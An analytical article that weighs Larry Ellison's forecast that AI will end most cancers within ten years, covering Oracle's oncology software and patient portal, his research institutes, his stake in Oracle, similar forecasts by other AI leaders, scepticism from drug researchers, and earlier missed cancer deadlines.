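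Much of the design of Oracle's records software for cancer care is still under discussion. Oracle is designing it under what it noted is a non-binding agreement with the Cancer Center Informatics Society (Ci4CC), the network of cancer centres that is also working with Oracle on trials. Ci4CC's *Shaping Tomorrow's Cancer Care with Oracle* lists a steering committee for 2026 and 2027 with specialists from MD Anderson, City of Hope, Mount Sinai and other leading hospitals. One working group meets each month to plan features such as chemotherapy scheduling and online tumour boards. Another, on exchanging data between different records systems, was not due to start until November 2026, although Ellison's offer to Epic's hospitals depends on that exchange.

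Their involvement is a good sign for the product, since they treat cancer and would have to use it. It is too early to know whether the module helps patients live longer, but trials of simpler software give some idea of what to expect. At Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, researchers randomly assigned 766 patients with metastatic cancer either to report their symptoms regularly through a website, which alerted nurses to serious problems, or to receive usual care. Median survival was 31.2 months with the website and 26.0 months without it. A later trial at 52 community clinics found no difference in survival, although patients who reported symptoms had a better quality of life. Software can improve cancer care by helping doctors and nurses notice problems sooner, but the survival gain in the more successful trial was only about five months.

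In June, Oracle also agreed to connect its records with Theator's reporting software for surgeons, which uses video of the operation, according to *Oracle Health Partners with Theator to Deliver AI-Native Surgical Video Analytics* (Pennic, 2026).

### The patient portal

Oracle's AI patient portal became generally available in the United States on 12 August 2026. Patients at hospitals that use Oracle's records software can read their notes, book appointments and ask for plain-language explanations of diagnoses and test results. The portal uses models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Oracle has set it up to refuse requests for a diagnosis or treatment advice and direct those patients to a doctor. It also labels text written by AI and cites its sources, according to Oracle (2026). Someone with a new cancer diagnosis could therefore use it to understand a biopsy report, but not to choose between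 surgery and radiotherapy.

The portal Ellison described in October is bigger, because it is meant to work across rival record systems and eventually cover the whole American population. Officials could then see up-to-date anonymous figures, such as how many hospital rooms were free. It is unclear whether early adopters received it in November 2026, as he had said they would. The August launch does not settle this, because that version works with Oracle's own records system.

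### The Ellison Medical Institute

In May 2016 Ellison gave $200 million to the University of Southern California (USC) for a new cancer institute, to be led by David Agus, a USC professor and oncologist. Lipinski (2016), in *$200 million gift launches Lawrence J. Ellison Institute for Transformative Medicine*, places the gift among the largest recent donations to cancer research and treatment. It is still small compared with public funding, as the US National Cancer Institute spends about that much every ten days.

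Ellison wanted mathematicians and physicists to work with cancer researchers. He expected them to find "new insights currently hidden in existing patient data". Los Angeles Business Journal's *Larry Ellison-Backed Cancer Institute Opens* repeats this quotation from 2016. He makes much the same argument about AI today.

The institute began on the USC campus and planned to move to an office building in West Los Angeles in April 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018). It moved in late 2020 and opened officially in 2021, after the pandemic had slowed its research. Agus put the clinic and the laboratories in the same building so that patients and researchers would meet. The lobby was to have an elephant sculpture by Jeff Koons because, Agus said, elephants don't get cancer. Elephants do get cancer, but rarely for such large animals, and they carry extra copies of the protective gene TP53.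 The institute later separated from USC and is now called the Ellison Medical Institute.

Its researchers have published useful work, some of it with AI. In 2020 a group from the institute and the software company Salesforce trained a program to predict from ordinary microscope slides of breast tumours whether the cancer had oestrogen receptors, which doctors check before prescribing hormone drugs. Given one tumour with receptors and one without, the program would score the one with receptors higher about 92% of the time. Most hospitals in rich countries already test for the receptors with a chemical stain, so the program would help more where good laboratories are scarce. Other researchers at the institute grow patients' tumour cells in the laboratory to study how they respond to drugs, but neither project comes close to a cure.

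On 4 November 2026, eight days after Ellison's forecast, the institute gave notice that it would permanently lay off 88 people in January 2027. Diniar (2026), in *Lembaga Riset Kanker Milik Larry Ellison PHK 88 Pegawai di Los Angeles*, relays the news from a Los Angeles Times report of 13 November. The institute did not explain the cuts when asked. Its LinkedIn profile lists 51 to 200 employees, so if that range is current, it is laying off at least 44% of its staff.

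The job cuts come at an awkward time for Ellison, but they are not evidence that he doubts his own forecast. An employer might cut this many jobs to save money, change direction or move the work elsewhere, and each reason would mean something different for the institute's cancer research.

### The Ellison Institute of Technology in Oxford

Ellison's plans in Oxford are much larger. The Ellison Institute of Technology (EIT) is a company, not a charity, and intends to earn money from its discoveries. Ellison paid £45 million for its six-acre site in 2021 and projected that he would invest £10 billion over ten years. Britain's finance minister, Rachel Reeves, called the plan a major vote of confidence in Oxford.

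By late 2025 Ellison was scaling back his Oxford institute, according to *Larry Ellison scales back £10 billion Oxford science initiative* in Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper. Cherwell attributes much of its account to more than a dozen people involved. Ellison had committed £2 billion of the £10 billion, and people close to the institute warned that the rest was not guaranteed. He had tightened his control over operations and cut the number of projects from between 10 and 20 to a handful. The remaining work covered AI and robotics, DNA sequencing, plant science and generative biology, which uses AI to design new proteins and other biological material. Programmes to prepare for pandemics had ended, and the African trial network now operated outside the institute.

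John Bell, the Oxford immunologist who was EIT's president, left in September 2025 after clashing with Ellison and the chief operating officer over what Cherwell calls their "downgraded vision". Santa Ono, a former president of the University of Michigan, replaced him as global president and stayed in the United States. One former employee complained of a "bait and switch".

The university has been more positive, saying the partnership "continues with real momentum". It receives £20 million a year from EIT, along with £30 million for scholarships. In September 2025 EIT also announced £118 million for Oxford's vaccine researchers, who will use AI to study how the immune system responds to common bacteria. It is unclear how far Ellison has gone beyond the £2 billion since then.

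A narrower programme may achieve more, because drug discovery needs steady money for many years and a few well-funded projects could do better than 20 thinly funded ones. None of the four remaining areas is specifically about cancer, but DNA sequencing and generative biology could both contribute to new cancer drugs, and perhaps to the personalised vaccines that Ellison described in 2025. Cherwell describes the surviving projects as longer-term, which fits poorly with his expectation that most cancers will be gone within five years.

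### Smaller ventures and earlier gifts

Project Ronin, Ellison's first attempt at cancer software, developed products that helped doctors and patients decide on treatment. Ellison funded the company and founded it in 2018 with Agus and Dave Hodgson, according to Bloomberg Law's *Larry Ellison’s Cancer Software Startup Project Ronin Is Closing*. It closed in early 2024 with about 150 employees, after struggling to find paying customers and running out of money, according to Becker's Hospital Review's summary of a report in The Register.

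We can learn more from Ronin's closure about selling software to hospitals than about cancer. A hospital has to connect a new product to its records, check that it is safe and train busy staff, and the savings may go to an insurer rather than the hospital. Oracle's oncology module has a better chance, because Oracle already supplies about a fifth of American hospitals and can afford to wait for customers. Even so, the people who know Ronin best may have learned how hard it is to get doctors to use a promising tool.

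Ellison and Agus have backed Imagene AI, an Israeli company, and Ellison led a $23 million investment in it in 2025. Its software searches digital images of biopsies for patterns that suggest particular mutations, and gives results within minutes. Genetic sequencing can take weeks, so the software might let a patient with lung cancer start the right drug sooner. It is promising for diagnosis, but it helps only patients whose mutations already have a matching drug.

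Ellison's longest record of giving is in research on ageing. The Ellison Medical Foundation, which he set up in 1997, gave scientists roughly $430 million, mostly to study the basic biology of ageing, and stopped making new grants in 2013. Some of that work is relevant to cancer, because many changes that come with age, such as accumulated DNA damage, also make cancer more likely.

In 2006 Ellison withdrew a planned $115 million donation to Harvard University for a health research institute after the university's president, Lawrence Summers, resigned. This is one reason to count only the £2 billion committed in Oxford, rather than the £10 billion projected.

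### Ellison's interest in the forecast

Ellison owned about 40% of Oracle in 2025, and the company's future depends much more on AI in general than on cancer software. Oracle's value approached $1 trillion in September that year, helped by a $300 billion contract to supply OpenAI with computing power, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle, OpenAI dig deep for patient empowerment*. At that valuation, a 1% rise in Oracle's shares would have added about $4 billion to the value of his stake, 20 times his gift to USC.

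Meeting the OpenAI contract has strained Oracle. The Jerusalem Post's *AI bet goes awry* reports that Oracle laid off about 21,000 people, roughly 13% of its staff, to help pay for it, and that its credit rating has since been cut. Oracle also had to find $7 billion in guarantees for connections to the power grid. It needs investors to keep lending, communities to accept data centres and customers to keep buying computing power for years. A public that expects AI to cure most cancers by 2036 is more likely to support all three. Ellison made his 48-hour vaccine claim at the launch of Stargate, the plan for new data centres.

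Oracle also uses the hope of a cure in its marketing. Its programme for the September summit listed a session called "The Future of Fighting Cancer". Verma's wording was far more cautious than Ellison's when she announced the Ci4CC agreement, saying the two organisations could speed up discoveries "that can help cure cancer".

Tony Blair, who interviewed Ellison in Dubai, runs an institute that has received $350 million from him since 2021, according to Cherwell. Blair may sincerely agree with Ellison's ideas, but he had a conflict of interest as the interviewer.

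Ellison can profit from the forecast and still believe it. He was funding medical research two decades before Oracle bought Cerner, and he gave the $200 million to USC six years before ChatGPT was released. His mother's death from cancer also gives him a personal reason to care, unrelated to Oracle's share price.

His ventures also give him better access to information than most business leaders have. He has worked with Agus for at least ten years, and EIT's scientists may have unpublished results. If Ellison had seen early evidence of a new kind of cancer drug, his confidence would be better justified, but he mentioned none in Las Vegas. Most of his known cancer projects involve records, images and clinical software. That experience qualifies him to judge how AI might help a hospital find patients for a trial or read a biopsy, but much less to say when drugs will cure metastatic cancer.

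## How medical researchers judge the timeline

By early December 2026, no named oncologist, cancer biologist or cancer organisation appears to have replied publicly to Ellison's forecast. The only cautions came from reporters such as Or-El, who wrote that the forecast was not an agreed medical assessment, and Diniar, who called it optimism and not a guarantee that every cancer would be curable within a decade.

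Researchers have said much more about similar forecasts from the heads of AI companies than about Ellison's. Most of their comments are replies to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who made his boldest claim two weeks after Ellison's talk. These comments show what specialists think of a ten-year deadline, although Amodei's forecast covered more diseases than Ellison's.

### What other AI leaders have forecast

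Amodei predicted in his October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He wrote of cancer, "Reductions of 95% or more in both mortality and incidence seem possible." He expected some rare and difficult cancers to remain.

Amodei's five to ten years would begin only once "powerful AI" existed, meaning systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners and running in millions of copies. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) highlights this condition, which is easy to leave out when quoting the essay.

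The 95% figure is more ambitious than the idea of compressed progress behind it. If the American death rate kept falling by 1.5% a year, it would fall by 53% in 50 years and 78% in 100 years. A 95% cut would take 198 years, or 148 at the 2% a year that Amodei assumed. AI would therefore have to do more than speed up the present trend, and a rough guess is that about half of that trend comes from people smoking less. Ellison's forecast would require less progress. Halving the death rate in ten years would mean making about 46 years of progress at the 1.5% rate, slightly less than the 50 years at the bottom of Amodei's range.

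Amodei has since repeated the forecast in several forms. In a *60 Minutes* interview, he said AI working with leading scientists might make medical progress ten times as fast and help find treatments for most cancers, according to ifeng's *Anthropic CEO Amodei Predicts* (2026). In September 2026, after Anthropic's model Claude found a molecular machine that may offer a new way to edit genes, he said AI could help cure most diseases in five to ten years (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). Sina's *AI Could "Cure Most Diseases" in the Next 10 Years* (2026) includes his condition that researchers use AI at every stage of biomedical research and development.

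In a video Anthropic released for investors on 10 November, ahead of its stock market listing, Amodei said cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) also quotes a more careful letter from Anthropic's founders, which describes AI as "potentially curing" such diseases. Like Ellison, Amodei was speaking to an audience he hoped would spend money. But according to Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, he has also conceded that talk of AI curing cancer is "more a cliche than it is inspiring" and that AI companies have not yet kept their big promises.

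Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. On *60 Minutes* in April 2025, he said AI might one day help cure all disease. Asked whether he meant the end of disease, he said it was within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so, I don't see why not." Shrivastav reports in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* that Hassabis also thinks AI could cut drug discovery from a decade to a few weeks. Hassabis also runs a drug company, Isomorphic Labs. In January 2026, he expected its first clinical trials by the end of that year, about a year later than he had said before.

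| Speaker | Date | What would happen | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | October 2024 | Cancer deaths and cases down 95% or more, possibly | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI |
| Hassabis | April 2025 | The end of disease | "Maybe" about 2035 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | September 2025 | "Maybe with 10GW of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer" | No date |
| Ellison | October 2026 | Most cancers gone | "Certainly" by October 2036 |
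| Amodei | November 2026 | Cancer and three other illnesses "relics of the past" | Before November 2036 |

Ellison's forecast is the narrowest of the dated ones, since it covers only cancer and only most of it, but he states it with the most confidence. Amodei and Hassabis, who both know more biology than Ellison does, hedged their forecasts with "I think", "seem possible" and "maybe".

### Replies from doctors and drug companies

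Within two days, many people who develop or study medicines had rejected Amodei's November deadline. Constantin reports that Karl Lauterbach, a doctor and former German health minister, said it was impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years.

Eric Topol, an American cardiologist who studies AI in medicine, also called the goal "impossible" in a post that Marcus (2026) reproduces in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*. Topol said he wished it would come true and was very optimistic about what AI would do for health. He considers himself a Hassabis "superfan", according to The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets*, so his objection is unlikely to come from dislike of the technology. But he was judging four groups of diseases together. He could think that most cancers are more likely than mental illness to disappear by 2036, and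 he has not said what he thinks of Ellison's narrower claim.

Dave Ricks, the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, thought Amodei's outcome would be amazing but was "not likely", because most of biology is still unmapped and proving that treatments work in randomised trials in people is the slowest part of the work. He expects AI to bring steady, incremental progress. Rod Wong, a doctor who describes himself as an "AI bull", expects development to get much faster but said companies aren't allowed to skip steps such as mouse experiments, manufacturing and clinical trials.

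Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a precision oncology company, wrote that a drug entering trials today will reach patients in the 2030s, which makes a cure within ten years very hard. He thought a realistic aim was "turning advanced cancer into a chronic disease people live with, like HIV". If that happened for most advanced cancers by 2036, deaths would fall sharply, and Ellison could claim to have been right on that measure. But clinics would have more cancer patients than now, many of them taking drugs for decades.

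Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, was blunter, calling such projections "complete BS". Shrivastav reports that Leiden cited Vertex's assessment of about 50 AI companies, which were asked to analyse 10,000 compounds. None independently produced a viable drug. This is a useful warning about sales claims, but it would be stronger with a comparison to human chemists, who also fail with most compounds. AI models have also improved so quickly that an assessment can go out of date in a year.

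Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, chose posts that agreed with him, and people who thought Amodei was right had less reason to write, so these replies are not a representative sample. Drug company executives also benefit if people believe their expertise will stay scarce. Still, the critics include several people who would profit if AI made drug development much faster, and they independently gave similar reasons.

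Support for the full ten-year claim is harder to find among medical researchers. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory in the United States, is a prominent exception and expects AI to lead to cures for most diseases within roughly a decade. His optimism comes partly from an experience in his own laboratory in 2025, when he showed OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro an unpublished result about T cells that had puzzled his team for months. Within minutes the model suggested a likely explanation and an experiment to test it. The example shows that AI can quickly supply a good hypothesis, though his team already had the data.

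Other supporters make narrower claims. Siddhartha Mukherjee, an oncologist who wrote a well-known history of cancer, co-founded Manas AI in 2025 to shorten drug discovery from about a decade to a few years. Eric Kelsic, who runs the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, told Transformer that AI will not cure cancer but will "absolutely" be a critical part of how people cure all disease.

No survey appears to have asked oncologists when most cancers will be eliminated. The closest is a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, in which 84% of AI experts and 44% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years. That question is much broader, and even someone who expected AI only to improve paperwork could agree. In 2015, researchers at University College London made one of the most hopeful of the older medical forecasts, saying it was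 realistic to expect that hardly anyone under 80 would die of cancer by 2050. Their forecast allowed 35 years, more than three times as long as Ellison's, and excluded people aged 80 and over.

In the Milken Institute's *Part 2: What Will Success Against Cancer Look Like in 2035?* (2026), a panel held in May, the moderator asked four speakers what one thing they would most like to see in another decade, which is about Ellison's outer deadline. Kent Bradley, a specialist in preventive medicine, wanted multi-cancer tests in ordinary use and better nutritional support for survivors. Stephanie Kauffman, who works for melanoma patients, wanted faster and more cooperative research funding. Björn Zoëga, who runs a large hospital in Saudi Arabia, hoped that the newest treatments would be available there and that personalised medicine would be practical. Jay Bradner, an oncologist at the drug company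 Amgen, wanted drugs for proteins that chemists have failed to block for 30 years. None of the four asked for the end of most cancers, even though people usually hope for more than they expect.

### Ideas or experiments

These replies reflect a disagreement about what holds cancer research back. AI could speed it up enormously if the main obstacle is a shortage of good ideas, but will help much less if it is the time needed to run experiments, treat patients and change how hospitals work.

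Bradner's account of his own work supports the first view. He told the Milken Institute audience that researchers now have so many ways to make a drug that "often the rate-limiting step is the awareness of the target itself". He also described how a single idea can make progress possible on an old problem. The protein c-MYC helps drive many cancers but has no pocket for a drug to fit into. Molecular glues get around this by using a second protein, as daraxonrasib does with RAS. Chemists could have looked for such molecules decades earlier if they had thought of it. A system that produced ideas of this quality every week could change the field.

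Transformer makes the opposing case, starting with AlphaFold, which AI companies often cite as a preview of what is coming. AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a huge public collection of protein structures that laboratories had spent about 50 years measuring. The inputs were clean, the answer was always a three-dimensional shape, and scientists could check it. Cancer has no equivalent collection. When doctors take a biopsy to find out why a drug stopped working, they see only some of the tumour's cells at one moment. Measuring what is inside a cell also kills it, so nobody can watch how that cell would have evolved.

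Old data will only partly fill the gap. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe has written that drug researchers have plenty of it but do not know how to clean and categorise it, or whether they can. Robots could collect more, but Jacob Kimmel, who runs NewLimit, a company working on ageing, told Transformer that they still struggle with much laboratory work because it involves constant small decisions by hand. He also said that some measurements, such as how long a primate lives, cannot be sped up.

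Emilia Javorsky, a physician and scientist at the Future of Life Institute, argues in the institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer* that biology's complexity, poor data and misaligned incentives limit progress more than a lack of intelligence does. The institute campaigns against a race to build superintelligent AI, so it has its own reason to doubt the benefits. But Javorsky does see realistic uses for AI in drug development, trials and medical bureaucracy.

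A formula from computing, Amdahl's law, gives the sceptics' argument a number. If AI makes a share p of a process s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

A drug might take five years to discover and test in animals, then ten years to go through trials and approval. If AI did the first part instantly, it would remove a third of the total time and make the whole process only 1.5 times as fast. The tenfold speed-up that Amodei described would require shortening the entire 15 years, including the trials, to 18 months.

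Amodei has a good answer to this, which is that a field's progress depends on more than how long one drug takes. Companies can test many drugs at once, and better drugs would save more lives even if every trial took as long as it does now. He also argued in his essay that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. A trial does need far fewer relapses or deaths to show that a drug works when the drug's effect is large.

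The scientist Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about drug development, disagrees with him about trials. According to Transformer, she says that improving the odds that a drug works does not speed up proving it. Both can be right. Raising a drug's chance of success from 5% to 50% would spare companies many failures without shortening the successful trials, but making the drug much more effective would shorten its trial. Even then, doctors would need five years of follow-up to learn whether patients stay well that long.

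The two also differ on regulation. Amodei wants the United States to move strong candidates through approval faster and warns regulators against "excessive skepticism" when AI produces treatments that work very well. Teslo wants more early trials in people, started sooner. Both want better surrogate endpoints. AI could help find them, but it would first need data from human trials run at today's speed.

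The hardest problem for the optimists is that tumours adapt. "You give a medicine—it responds, it adapts, it grows," Bradner said. Researchers learn how a tumour escapes a new drug by studying patients who relapse, and only then can they use that knowledge to design the next drug. Doctors needed several decades of successive trials to turn childhood leukaemia from a disease that killed nearly every patient into one that is curable in about 90% of them. If each round took about four years, as daraxonrasib did from its first patient to approval, Ellison's decade would allow two full rounds and the start of a third. Even at the pace of osimertinib, a lung cancer drug that took less than three years, it would allow only three full rounds. To meet his deadline, AI would have to predict most forms of resistance before they appear in patients. It might do this for some cancers, and that would be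 the best sign that the sceptics are wrong.

Institutions can slow progress even when the science is clear. Kauffman told the Milken Institute audience that about 90% of melanomas come from ultraviolet light, and that five-year survival is 99% if doctors find a skin melanoma early and 35% if they find it late. But she said 40% of Americans live in areas with too few dermatologists, where getting an appointment can take five or six months. She would like people to be able to photograph a suspicious mole and have AI help decide whether it is urgent, though she said the technology was not ready.

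Zoëga replied that family doctors in Saudi Arabia already send such cases to specialists digitally, and patients travel only if they need treatment. His example shows that a health system can remove a bottleneck without a scientific breakthrough. He also said that getting doctors to work differently from how they trained is "the hardest thing". AI can remove some routine work, but hospitals still have to agree to change. Anthropic's founders claim it has cut the time to write a trial report "from months to minutes".

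On the evidence so far, the sceptics have the stronger case about the next five years, because nearly all the treatments that will reach patients in that time are already in trials. The second five years are less certain. Nobody has measured how much better a drug could be if a much more capable AI chose the target, designed the molecule and picked the patients, and the sceptics' arguments about timing do not settle that question.

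### Earlier deadlines

Cancer researchers and officials have set deadlines before, and the record is poor. In December 1969 campaigners led by the philanthropist Mary Lasker bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Nixon that he could cure cancer. They proposed 1976 as the deadline, asking, "Why don't we try to conquer cancer by America's 200th birthday?" Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in 1971. The law set no date for a cure, but it gave the National Cancer Institute more independence and authorised about $1.6 billion over three years. The institute's budget had more than tripled by 1977.

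Some of the most ambitious later goals came from within the medical profession. In February 2003 Andrew von Eschenbach, a cancer surgeon who was then director of the National Cancer Institute, set the goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015. He expected early detection and drugs based on new knowledge of genetics to make cancer a condition patients could live with, much as Kirchuk does now, but he did not promise that people would stop getting it.

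| Goal | Deadline | Promise | US cancer death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasker's campaign, 1969 | 1976 | Conquer cancer | Rose slightly from 1971 |
| National Cancer Institute, 1986 | 2000 | Halve the death rate from 1985 | Fell by about 6% |
| American Cancer Society, 1996 | 2015 | Halve the death rate from 1990 | Fell by 26% |
| National Cancer Institute, 2003 | 2015 | End suffering and death from cancer | Fell by about 17% from 2003 |

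The American Cancer Society came closest, achieving about half of what it had hoped for in 25 years. The number of Americans dying of cancer each year rose from about 557,000 to 596,000 during von Eschenbach's 12 years, because the population grew and aged.

The work was still valuable, even though it missed these deadlines. In the 1970s doctors combined a new drug, cisplatin, with older ones and began to cure more than half of men with metastatic testicular cancer, up from about one in ten. The 1971 law also funded basic research that later drugs depended on. Lasker's campaigners had underestimated how much researchers still had to learn. Researchers did not show that cancer can start from faults in a cell's own normal genes until 1976, after the campaigners had proposed their deadline.

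Von Eschenbach's failure is more relevant to Ellison's forecast, because he too relied on a powerful new technology. Sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022. Over that period, the American cancer death rate kept falling at the same steady pace. Better sequencing led to some excellent drugs, but scientists still had to work out what the mutations meant, make the drugs and test them in patients.

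A sequencing machine produces data for people to interpret, but AI can do some of the interpreting, which weakens the comparison. AI can also design molecules, write software and plan experiments, so it could speed up several steps at once. No earlier campaign could add the equivalent of a million researchers. The old deadlines are therefore weak evidence about how fast AI can generate ideas, but much better evidence about how long ideas take to reduce deaths, because patients, trials and hospitals have changed far less than computers. They also show that experts close to the research can be badly overconfident about a date, and Ellison has less expertise than von Eschenbach had.

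Some cancer funders are funding AI without promising a date for a cure. Cancer Grand Challenges, run by the National Cancer Institute and the charity Cancer Research UK, has committed $10 million to AI "co-scientists" (*Cancer Grand Challenges awards $10M to research team*, The Cancer Letter, 20 November 2026). These agents could help researchers analyse data, generate hypotheses and suggest experiments. The hope is that they will narrow an "incredibly large combinatorial universe of cancer questions".

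Some early evidence supports this approach. In 2025 Google researchers reported that they had used their own AI co-scientist to select existing drugs to try against acute myeloid leukaemia, and that some of them suppressed leukaemia cells in the laboratory. The funders behind the new award seem to expect AI to help researchers choose what to test, but their financial commitment is small, since the programme usually gives a team up to $25 million.
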